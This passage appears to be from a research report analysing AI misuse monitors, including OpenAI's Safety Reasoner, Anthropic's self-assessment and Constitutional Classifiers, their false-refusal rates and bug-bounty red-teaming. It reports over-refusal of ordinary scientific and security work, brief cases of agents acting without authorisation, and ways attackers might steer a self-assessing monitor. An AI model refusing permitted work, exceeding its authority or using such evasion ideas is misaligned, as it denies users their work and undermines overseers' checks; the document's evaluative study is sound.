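An ordinary classifier learns the policy only from examples that people or models have labelled, so a change of policy requires new labels and retraining. With Safety Reasoner, OpenAI can edit the policy text instead, which it says is faster than retraining. The time saved may be small, since Anthropic needed only 30 to 40 minutes to make a patched classifier in its 2025 test. Most of the delay in that test came from evaluation and deployment, which an edited policy presumably also needs.

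OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner only on selected conversations because reasoning is slow and uses a lot of compute. For biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier first picks out conversations on the relevant topic. OpenAI designs this classifier for high recall, the share of relevant conversations it catches. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are relevant, matters less at this stage because a wrong flag only uses some extra compute, as in Anthropic's cascade.

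Safety Reasoner then sorts the guarded model's output into detailed categories, which determine how the system responds. For image generation and the video generator Sora 2, it evaluates the output step by step and blocks unsafe results in real time. In some other cases it runs asynchronously, so the user gets the reply without waiting and OpenAI can step in afterwards.

### What OpenAI reports about the two tiers

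OpenAI has used this arrangement for models that it treats as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. One was ChatGPT agent, a 2025 system that can browse the web and run code. Its system card, the safety document published with the product, summarizes an internal report on the safeguards and leaves out details that might help attackers.

*ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that the monitor scored 84% on one test set and that the agent's own safety training prevented bad outputs for 88% and 97% of inputs on two others. If the 84% is recall, the monitor missed about one in six harmful cases.

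The recall of a two-tier system is the product of two numbers:

overall recall = topic classifier's recall × reasoning model's recall on what it receives

If the topic classifier caught 95% of harmful conversations (an invented figure) and the reasoning model caught 84% of those, the system would catch about 80%. Multiplying the 12% and 16% failure rates of the safety training and the monitor gives about 2%, which is not a reliable estimate of how often both would fail, because the rates come from different test sets and a prompt that defeats one layer may be more likely than average to defeat the other. According to the LessWrong commentary, sophisticated users will probably get past these safeguards more often than the tests suggest.

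OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same "High" classification for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) extended the stricter treatment to cyberattacks, for the first time in a general-purpose model. By July 2026, all three GPT-5.6 models had the classification in both areas. According to NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 still has a fast topic classifier that looks for cyber or biological content and a reasoning model that reviews what the classifier flags. On Sol and Terra, OpenAI added the activation classifiers to these two monitors.

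For cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. This figure is weak evidence about recall or precision. The increase probably arose because OpenAI now blocks a wider range of requests or because Sol attracts more of them. If the traffic and the definition of harm had stayed the same, the earlier safeguards would have caught at most a tenth of such activity. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter measures can hinder harmless users.

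### What the 16% is a share of

OpenAI wrote in its October 2025 announcement that the share of total compute used for safety reasoning "has ranged as high as 16%" in some recent launches. This is one of the few figures OpenAI has published on how much compute its safeguards use.

OpenAI does not define "total compute", but it most naturally means all the computing used to serve the product, including the safety checks. If so, OpenAI's 16% for safety reasoning is a share of the total, while Anthropic's 23.7% is an overhead on top of the other computing. OpenAI's figure is equivalent to an overhead of 19% (16 ÷ 84), and Anthropic's is equivalent to 19.2% of the total (23.7 ÷ 123.7). The two companies' figures are therefore closer than they look, although Anthropic's is based on prices for one pair of models and OpenAI's may be a measurement.

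It is also unclear what counts as "safety reasoning". OpenAI trains its chat models to reason about safety policies before they answer, a method it calls deliberative alignment, and that reasoning also uses computing. The 16% figure appears at the end of a passage about Safety Reasoner, so it probably covers only that model, though it may also include the small topic classifiers.

OpenAI gives the figure for "some of our recent launches" without saying which ones. The same announcement mentions image generation, Sora 2, GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, and checking a video at several stages of generation is a very different job from reading a chat. The figure is also a maximum. OpenAI says it often launches a model with stricter policies and relatively heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks, so the share could be much lower after the first few weeks.

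People outside OpenAI also can't tell from the percentage how much traffic Safety Reasoner reviews. A 19% overhead could mean that it reviews 19% of conversations, using as much compute on each as generating the replies took, or 76% of them, using a quarter as much.

### The open models and their test results

With the announcement, OpenAI released two models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which take the same approach as Safety Reasoner. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with Safety Reasoner, the reasoning version of GPT-5, and the gpt-oss models they are based on.

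| Model | Correct under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column look poor because each model applies several policies to a text at once, and a single wrong label makes the whole answer wrong. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. If the errors were independent, a score of 52.2% would mean about 88% accuracy on each policy if there were five policies, and about 94% if there were ten.

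Further training on policy labelling raised this score by 12 to 14 percentage points over the ordinary gpt-oss models. Model size made much less difference. The 20b model came within three points of the 120b model on the strict test and did as well or slightly better on the two public tests.

F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low. It can't show which error a model makes more often, because an F1 of 80% could mean 80% for both, or 70% recall with 93% precision. ToxicChat consists of requests to an open-source chatbot, and the 2022 set covers subjects such as hate and self-harm. OpenAI trained the open models without additional biological or cybersecurity data. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well OpenAI's own monitors detect weapons requests or cyberattacks.

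OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that their small fine-tuned classifiers beat a larger model that had only instructions. Labs can gather that much data, since Anthropic's early biological-weapons set had about 70,000 prompts. A reasoning model is more useful when a threat is new, examples are scarce or the policy is still changing.

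The written reasoning is meant to show developers how the model reached a verdict, but OpenAI warns that it can include invented content that does not reflect the policy. Users can also get the open models to break their instructions. In one test, a user tried to make the model say "access granted" when a system instruction prohibited it. The 120b model resisted 73% of the time and the 20b model 51%, both worse than the models they were based on. OpenAI considers this less important because users are not supposed to chat with these models, but an attacker can still address a monitor in the text it has to read. The test used a chat setting, so its failure rates may not carry over to classification.

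The 20b model is cheap to run. It has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token, according to Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a page on a marketplace for AI models, lists a price of $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading a Claude.ai exchange of average length and a 2,000-token policy, then writing 500 tokens of reasoning, would cost about 0.18 cents, or 2.7% of the price of the exchange itself on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet's price probably includes a bigger profit margin, so the ratio of computing costs may be higher. Even so, an internal model that accounts for up to 16% of compute is probably much larger than the 20b model, or OpenAI uses it on products with very different costs.

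### How self-assessment reuses the KV cache

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's alternative, in which Claude assesses its own conversations without a second model. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction that asks it, roughly, to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. The user never sees the assessment, and the system leaves it out of the later conversation.

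This is cheap because of the KV cache, short for key-value cache. At each token, every layer of a language model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the model needs from earlier text, and the keys help determine which earlier tokens are relevant. The model compares the current query with every key so far and uses the results to weight the values:

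output at token t = the sum, over every token i up to t, of α_i × value_i

α_i = exp(query_t · key_i ÷ √d) ÷ the sum of exp(query_t · key ÷ √d) over those tokens

Here d is the length of a key. The serving software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. A prompt cache keeps these keys and values for later requests, but a different model cannot use them.

When Claude finishes a reply, the whole conversation is already in its KV cache, so the system only has to process the new instruction and generate the assessment. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), an article about Anthropic's method on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), puts the assessment at about 10 tokens and the added computing at less than 2%, based on production traffic. Replies on Claude.ai in the 2025 sample averaged 607 tokens, and 10 more is 1.6% of that, so the figure is plausible if generating text accounts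 for most of the computing.

Ten tokens are enough for a few short codes but not for a full sentence as well. Claude may write the explanation only for conversations it flags, which would barely affect the average.

Anthropic's 2025 study of reused computation had already tested a similar method as a baseline, appending a classification question to the guarded model's prompt without training the model for the task. Self-assessment adds that training. According to Phoenix, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments, which Claude then learned to imitate. The training loss covered only the assessments, not the conversations before them, so Claude did not also learn to write harmful requests or answer them.

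A second stage used reinforcement learning, with Claude scored on correct formatting, the harmful-or-not verdict, the category, the subcategory, whether it had refused, and how close its priority score was to the teacher's.

### What the 78% measures

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues set it to flag 1% of the conversations that the stronger classifier had classified as harmless.

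The stronger classifier is a capable model with written instructions, so the 78% measures agreement with another model. If self-assessment and the stronger classifier both miss a harmful conversation, the score does not drop. If only self-assessment catches it, that counts as a false positive. The percentage could therefore overstate or understate how much real misuse the method finds. Phoenix similarly reports that Claude is likely to share the blind spots of the teacher it learned from.

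At the same 1% false-positive rate, the smallest of four model sizes caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. A company that asked a small chat model to check itself in this way would still need a separate classifier, so it would not save money.

The method also worked on kinds of harm missing from its training. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud, recall on the missing subject hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or more. A conventional classifier depends much more on its examples. Claude presumably recognises fraud because it learned what fraud is before the assessment training.

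### Why a 1% false-positive rate suits later review

Because harmful conversations are rare, most flags are mistakes even at a 1% false-positive rate. If 1,000 of every million conversations were harmful, which is probably too high, that rate would produce about 9,990 mistaken flags and at most 1,000 correct ones.

| | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
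| Flagged | 780 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 220 | 989,010 |

Only 7% of the flagged conversations are harmful, so blocking all of them would stop nearly 10,000 harmless conversations per million. Anthropic's final 2026 classifier system would have refused 0.05% of traffic, or about 500 per million.

False flags are much easier to manage when they are used for later review, because no user loses an answer and reviewers can start with the highest priority scores. Anthropic also groups the flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety staff. If each harmless conversation independently had a 1% chance of a flag, an account with 100 of them in a day would have less than one chance in ten million of getting ten or more flags. Real errors are not independent, since a toxicologist who asks about toxins all day can be flagged repeatedly, but grouping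 still removes most one-off mistakes.

Anthropic also tested self-assessment as a real-time block, but it only reduced attackers' success rate from 79% to 54%, stopping about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A block shows attackers which message to reword before trying again, while silent flags give them no such feedback, at least until Anthropic closes the account. Blocking would also require the service to hold back the whole reply until Claude had written the assessment, which comes after the reply.

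Review after the fact works best against misuse that continues for days. Phoenix reports that self-assessment found that a single API customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US centre for missing and exploited children. In September 2026, self-assessment exposed a group that was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate online romance and investment scams. It found some misuse that other classifiers had missed, but these cases can't establish its catch rate without a count of what it missed. Silent review is much less useful when a single answer could do serious damage, because the user already has the answer.

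Anthropic can also adjust the assessment through the instruction. For authorised security research, an administrator can add a note naming the software under test. Claude then stops flagging work on that software but still flags attacks on other targets.

### Can a misled model judge itself?

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on a model that may have just been jailbroken. A jailbreak that gets Claude to help with an attack might also lead it to classify the conversation as harmless. A small external classifier is worse at interpreting conversations, but the jailbreak has not already worked on it.

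There is evidence that models often recognise the harm in harmful requests they comply with, contrary to what the objection assumes. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, an online post about tests of misuse detectors, describes some leading models as lacking "metacognitive coherence", meaning that they will answer questions they would classify as harmful if asked. The same models detect misuse fairly well with a basic prompt. This is a weakness in their refusals, but self-assessment depends on the model's ability to recognise harm when asked.

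*Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) found a similar result in much smaller models. The researchers interrupted each model every 32 tokens and measured how strongly it judged its own partial answer to be harmful. Harmless answers mostly scored close to zero, while the scores for harmful ones were higher or more spread out. The pattern also appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained as an assistant, so recognising harmful text does not depend on training to refuse.

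Neither result involves an attacker who knows an assessment is coming. Such an attacker could write instructions for the assessment into the conversation, for example by claiming that a later safety question is part of a game. The 54% success rate against real-time blocking suggests persistent attackers can find an attack that works. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner also processes hostile text, but it starts from the policy and has no earlier replies of its own to be consistent with.

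O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-checks and independent controls. Zhang and colleagues also present self-assessment as an additional layer, and have used its findings to improve Anthropic's other classifiers. Self-assessment is least reliable as a check on Claude's own conduct. Anthropic says it has recorded cases in which Claude, working as an agent, took actions the user had not authorised. But a future model that deceived a user in its reply could also be deceptive in its assessment.

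## How often harmless requests are refused

When a classifier mistakenly blocks a request, the user loses an answer and sometimes the work that depended on it, whereas a mistaken flag from a silent monitor doesn't affect the user. Anthropic's two papers on Constitutional Classifiers report four main refusal rates, from about 44% down to 0.05%. Much of that drop is real, but the four rates count different things.

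### What each figure counts

Most of these classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the 0.38-point figure is for one that covers only chemical weapons.

| Classifiers | Subject | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | CBRN weapons | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused | About 44% |
| Improved version, 2025 | CBRN weapons | False refusals on Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% |
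| Chemical-weapons version, 2025 | Chemical weapons | Extra refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points |
| Final system, 2026 | CBRN weapons | Share of queries flagged on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% |

Paid attackers tested the prototype. Sharma and colleagues then built the improved version with a longer list of harmless subjects, more kinds of rewriting and new thresholds, but kept the prototype's constitution. The refusal rate fell from 44% to 1.74%, and the improved version also stopped more of a sample of the attackers' prompts. Most of the prototype's refusals therefore seem to have added no protection, although the attackers never tested the improved version.

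The 0.38 figure is the increase in refusals, in percentage points, when the classifiers were added. In a random sample of conversations from free and paying users, Claude refused about 19 more in every 5,000 with the classifiers than without them. Because that count is so small, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. Cunningham and colleagues later cite the result as "a refusal rate of 0.38%", which leaves out the requests that Claude refused without the classifiers.

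The 0.05% rate comes from the shadow deployment of December 2025, in which the system flagged requests but did not block them. The rate could be higher or lower once blocking begins, because users may rephrase blocked questions or give up on conversations.

### Why the 87% drop compares unlike things

Anthropic advertised the final system's 0.05% as "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system". That compares 0.05% with the original 0.38%, but the 0.38% counts conversations and the 0.05% counts queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. If each conversation had eight queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, about 0.4% of conversations would contain a block, and there would be no drop. Real blocks probably cluster in a few conversations, so the true rate per conversation is likely to be lower than 0.4%.

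The comparison also puts Anthropic's newer system at a disadvantage, because it covers all CBRN weapons, while the older one covered only chemical weapons and so had fewer opportunities to make mistakes. Compared with the 1.74% for the broader 2025 version, the drop would be 97%, though the two figures might still be in different units.

A better comparison is in the 2026 paper itself, where Cunningham and colleagues list the refusal rates of four systems on production traffic.

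| System | Refusal rate | Change from the oldest system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | −48% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | −51% |
| Final system, with a probe first | 0.050% | −32% |

On these figures, the final system refuses about a third less than its predecessor, not 87% less. Even this comparison is rough, because the paper is inconsistent about how the rates were measured. According to a caption, they come from each system's first week after deployment, but the main text describes a month of shadow deployment for the final system. The traffic presumably also changed between the tests.

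The final system refuses 39% more queries than the two-stage cascade, or about 140 more per million, but uses an eighth as much computing. The probe's tendency to flag harmless scientific questions may explain some of the extra refusals.

Anthropic had announced a larger improvement before the 2026 paper appeared. When it launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers and twofold since releasing Opus 4 that May. A tenth of 0.38% is 0.038%, and half of 0.073% is about 0.036%, so those claims closely fit the two intermediate systems. The tenfold claim appears to compare different units, as the 87% figure does, while the twofold claim is a fairer comparison.

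### Setting thresholds on public conversations

To test different thresholds before release, developers need a set of ordinary requests. Anthropic used two public collections. WildChat contains about a million conversations between members of the public and ChatGPT. OR-Bench contains 80,000 prompts designed to reveal over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues report in *RefusalBench* (2026) that, among the 32 chat models originally tested on OR-Bench, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more of these prompts.

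For the chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- At most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on WildChat conversations with several turns
- At most 5% of single WildChat prompts refused
- At most 5 percentage points of extra refusals on OR-Bench

Ordinary conversations, such as those in WildChat, contain few alarming words, so a threshold could block very few of them and still block most harmless questions about poisons. OR-Bench tests for this with harmless prompts that sound harmful. Its limit is looser because these prompts are harder to classify.

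The 0.38-point increase on Claude.ai is not far below the 0.5-point limit the researchers chose for longer conversations, so it is partly a result of that choice. A looser limit would probably have led to more refusals and more attacks being caught.

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used a stricter refusal target of 0.1% on WildChat, so some of the improvement since 2025 may come from that change rather than from better classifiers. Thresholds set to this target still produced different refusal rates on production traffic, with 0.073% for the separate input and output classifiers and 0.038% for the exchange classifier.

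The choice of test conversations can matter even more. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes several monitors with thresholds set to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers filtered both collections in the same way, but LMSYS-Chat-1M had a larger share of English text and many prompts with personal details blanked out.

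Raising the thresholds to bring false refusals back to 1% on the second collection let through many more harmful requests. In a test of 344 requests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard missed 162 at the WildChat threshold and 270 at the higher one. Misses by WildGuard, another downloadable classifier, rose from 177 to 258. A developer who reports a 1% false refusal rate therefore needs to say which conversations it was measured on.

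### How many flags are correct when misuse is rare

Anthropic's post describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused. The difference between the two rates depends on how many of the refused queries were harmful.

The system flags 0.05% of queries, or 500 in every million. The next table shows how many of those 500 flags would be correct at three hypothetical levels of misuse, assuming the system catches 95% of harmful queries.

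| Harmful queries per million | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 10 | About 490 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 405 | 19% |
| 400 | 380 | 120 | 76% |

If requests for help with CBRN weapons are as rare as in the first row, 49 of every 50 blocked queries are harmless, and Anthropic's description is nearly accurate. In the last row, the false refusal rate would be only 0.012%, so the published figure would overstate how often the system refuses harmless queries. The number of harmful queries can't be much higher than in the last row, because at a 95% catch rate, anything above about 530 per million would produce more than 500 correct flags.

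*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, tries to avoid the base-rate fallacy, which here means ignoring how rare harmful cases are, by calculating precision as if 8% of cases were harmful. To count as informative, a monitor must miss no more than 25% of harmful cases and have a precision of at least 70%.

A monitor that misses exactly 25% of harmful cases can meet that standard while wrongly flagging up to 2.8% of harmless ones. If only one case in 10,000 were harmful, that limit would fall to about 0.003%. Every false-positive rate Anthropic has reported for its classifiers is far higher, so a block alone is poor evidence that a user meant harm, at least where misuse is that rare.

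### How a small rate adds up

A rate of 0.05% means one block in every 2,000 queries. Someone who sends 12 queries each working day sends about 3,000 in a year. If each query has the same independent chance of a block, the chance of at least one block in n queries is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^n

| Queries | Average number of blocks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
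| 3,000 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99% |

A regular user would therefore probably have a request blocked within a year, even though the rate per query seems tiny. For most people, one or two blocks would be a small nuisance. With Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also let users continue an interrupted conversation on the older Sonnet 4.

Automated work can be more vulnerable to refusals, because a program may send thousands of queries in a short time and may be unable to rephrase one that the system has blocked. Weidener and colleagues give the example of a protein-design pipeline in which each step uses the result of the last, so a refusal at any step stops the whole job.

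The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because people tend to ask about the same subjects repeatedly. Suppose everyone sends 3,000 queries a year and 1% of users receive all the blocks. The average is still 1.5 blocks per user, but those 1% have 150 queries blocked each, or 5% of their total, which is a hundred times the published rate.

### Chemists, biologists and security workers

The 2025 paper has evidence of this concentration in two appendices. Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on chemistry questions of different kinds.

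| Test | Extra or false refusals |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA | 26.05% |

MMLU is a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GPQA's science questions are much harder. The WildChat result is the closest to normal use. The researchers had a model pick out conversations about chemistry and sampled 1,000 of them. Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, almost doubling the total. At 3.4% per question, a chemist who asked 20 independent questions would have an even chance that the classifiers would block at least one.

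The GPQA result suggests that false refusals become more common as the science becomes more advanced. Sharma and colleagues think this is because their classifiers are not good enough at difficult chemistry. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. They also use more computing, so a company that saves money with a smaller one may refuse more of scientists' harmless requests. The harmless list in the constitution can help, but only with the subjects it includes.

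In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues at Applied Scientific Intelligence found very high refusal rates for biologists' requests. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions that differed mainly in the protein. The harmless version used an ordinary human protein, such as a common target for cancer drugs. The riskiest version used a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. They sent each prompt five times to 19 models.

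| Model | Refused, ordinary human proteins | Refused, riskiest proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Opus 4.6 refused a third of the harmless prompts, more than 600 times the 0.05% average for Sonnet 4.5. These figures include any refusals by the model itself, so they do not directly measure how often Anthropic's classifiers refuse. Nearly all of Claude's refusals cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues consider this consistent with a filter that gives standard replies, but they do not claim to know which part of the service was responsible.

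Refusals also varied with the task. Overall, the four Claude models tested refused 83.6% of harmless enzyme-design prompts, compared with 10.1% of harmless prompts about predicting a protein's structure. Refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, while the score on the riskiest prompts could not improve because it was already 100%. Whether 100% is the right score is debatable, since those prompts described legitimate research.

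Chat models also refuse harmless requests from security workers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three chat models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts. They refused 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none of those about reading activity logs.

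The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to refuse prompts with such claims because attackers make them too. These refusals, which include vague or evasive answers, came from chat models that are now old. But a separate classifier faces the same difficulty, since it cannot check from the text whether a user has permission.

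### Telling apart requests on the same subject

Ordinary over-refusal tests can miss wrongly refused requests from specialists such as malware analysts. XSTest, one of the first of these tests, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A classifier can do well on it by learning that a few alarming words are often harmless. Distinguishing a malware analyst from a malware author is harder, because both write about malware in detail.

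In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested that distinction with pairs of requests that had the same subject and a similar form, but only one request in each pair asked for something harmful. Schwarz trained probes on the activations of five downloadable models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday ones for each model, and set the thresholds to catch about 95% of harmful requests.

Schwarz used AUROC to measure how well the probes ranked requests. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so a perfect score is 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored at least 0.996 on a broad test, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. At the chosen thresholds, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in those pairs and blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probe for one version of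 Llama blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. The same probes blocked few prompts in XSTest.

Fitting the thresholds to other pairs did not solve the problem, as the two error rates still averaged 23% to 33%. Other kinds of probe blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of harmful ones. Training on matched pairs did restore the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in the three models Schwarz tried. Anthropic's probe probably does better than these because its training data already includes harmless examples close to the forbidden subject, and far more of them. The experiment still shows how a probe can have a low average false refusal rate and be almost useless to specialists.

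### Recent tests of downloadable guard models

Researchers outside the labs can't run Anthropic's classifiers directly, but they can test guard models, which are classifiers that anyone can download. Most guard models cover a wide range of harms, so their error rates are not comparable with those of classifiers for CBRN weapons.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports results for 1,100 dangerous medical requests and 1,000 ordinary clinical questions. Three small guard models caught 97.5% to 98.6% of the dangerous requests.

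| Guard model | Dangerous requests blocked | Ordinary clinical questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 3.8% |

A chat model can respond to a dangerous medical request by steering the person towards safe help, which is sometimes better than blocking the request. When the researchers put Llama Guard in front of a Llama chat model, harmful answers almost disappeared, but the score for safe redirection fell from 96.2 to 1.3. The guard blocked requests that the chat model, on its own, had mostly handled safely.

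Some guard models also react to individual words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) includes a test on harmless prompts that contain phrases typical of attempts to hijack a model's instructions. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such phrase and 10.62% of those with three. Each group had only about 113 prompts, so its mistakes rose from 2 to 12. Qwen3Guard's mistakes rose from none to 4.

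ShieldGemma made no mistakes on that test. But *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guard models on prompts, written reasoning and final answers, lists the ShieldGemma models among the worst for over-refusal. They wrongly flagged harmless text much more often than they missed harmful text. The tests use different prompts and may use different versions of the model, but either result alone would mislead a buyer about how often ShieldGemma refuses harmless requests.

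Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* tells developers that the filters target a narrow category of CBRN content and may sometimes block legitimate requests. It doesn't say how often this happens in each profession, so a developer who builds software for chemists would have to measure the rate.

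## What the red-teaming numbers show

A low refusal rate is useful only if the classifier still stops attackers. Anthropic tests this mainly by paying people to attack its systems and counting how many forbidden questions they get answered. Comparisons between systems are rough because there were few serious successes and Anthropic changed the rules between programmes.

### The 2025 bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues ran a two-month bug bounty, an offer of money for reports of security flaws, through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

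The researchers estimated the hours from usage logs by dividing time into equal blocks and counting a block as worked if the participant sent a query in it. They set the block length to match the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000" hours in the paper's abstract corresponds to the bottom of this interval. The researchers warn that participants may have overstated their hours in the survey, which would inflate the estimate.

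Participants submitted 113 reports, and the researchers discarded 28, mostly because they were not applicable or covered the wrong subject. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required detail similar to an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. The researchers did not count one apparent success because it depended on the deployment error that let text through after a flag.

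Success also depended heavily on the question. Over 30 reports met the half-detail standard on the easiest question, but only four did on the hardest, so a different set of ten questions could have produced a quite different result.

### How the rubric works

A language model graded the answers against a rubric, which is a list of topics that a good answer should cover. To make one, the researchers had a helpful-only model answer the question five times. Another model picked out the key phrases in each answer, grouped them by topic and merged the lists, keeping what the answers had in common. The grader then counted how many topics an attacker's answer covered. The pass mark was half the average score of the helpful-only answers, rounded up:

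pass mark = ⌈average helpful-only score ÷ 2⌉

One rubric had 12 topics, and the helpful-only answers covered 9.2 of them on average. The passing mark was half that average, or 4.6, so an attacker needed to cover five of the 12 topics to pass.

The rubric's main weakness is that an answer can mention the right topics without being usable. Sharma and colleagues describe an answer that scored 8 out of 12 but was less useful than an answer from an unguarded model. They concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers, which would make the success counts too high.

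The scores could also be too low. Because the rubric comes from a model's own answers, a correct answer that uses a different approach could score badly. The rubric also gives every topic equal weight, although one missing detail can ruin a procedure and another may hardly matter. Participants had no financial reason to improve an answer once it passed, so their scores may understate what they could have extracted.

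The researchers also replayed a random 10% of the participants' queries on several systems. The helpful-only model, which had no safeguards, gave a passing answer to only about 16%. Ordinary Claude did so for 14%, Claude with an input classifier for 2%, and Claude with both classifiers for 0.5%. The classifiers made a large difference, but about five in six queries failed even on the helpful-only model, so the number of red-teaming queries is much larger than the number of serious tests.

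### Automated tests of the affordable version

The bounty tested the prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The 2025 paper has only automated results for the version with 23.7% overhead. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% is much higher than the 14% for the participants' queries, partly because Sharma and colleagues had removed prompts that did not work on a helpful-only model. No single way of transforming the questions got answers to all ten.

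The pass mark was also lower in this test, at a quarter of the average helpful-only score and at least two topics, and a language model had to confirm that the answer addressed the original question. The 4.4% is therefore not comparable with the bounty results.

With 10,000 prompts, the sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points either way. But that margin applies only to prompts of the same kind, and a person who changes tactics after every block will try other kinds. The researchers also set the thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, which may have made the result look slightly better than it should.

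Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report gives an example of how poorly automated scores can predict how well classifiers resist human attackers. On a set of effective attacks saved from earlier red teaming, the classifiers Anthropic was about to release blocked 98.3%. An earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of human attack without a universal jailbreak, blocked only 93.1%. The newer classifiers also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised biology prompts, but Anthropic cautioned that they were smaller, had a stricter limit on false refusals, and might be less robust than the systems people had tested.

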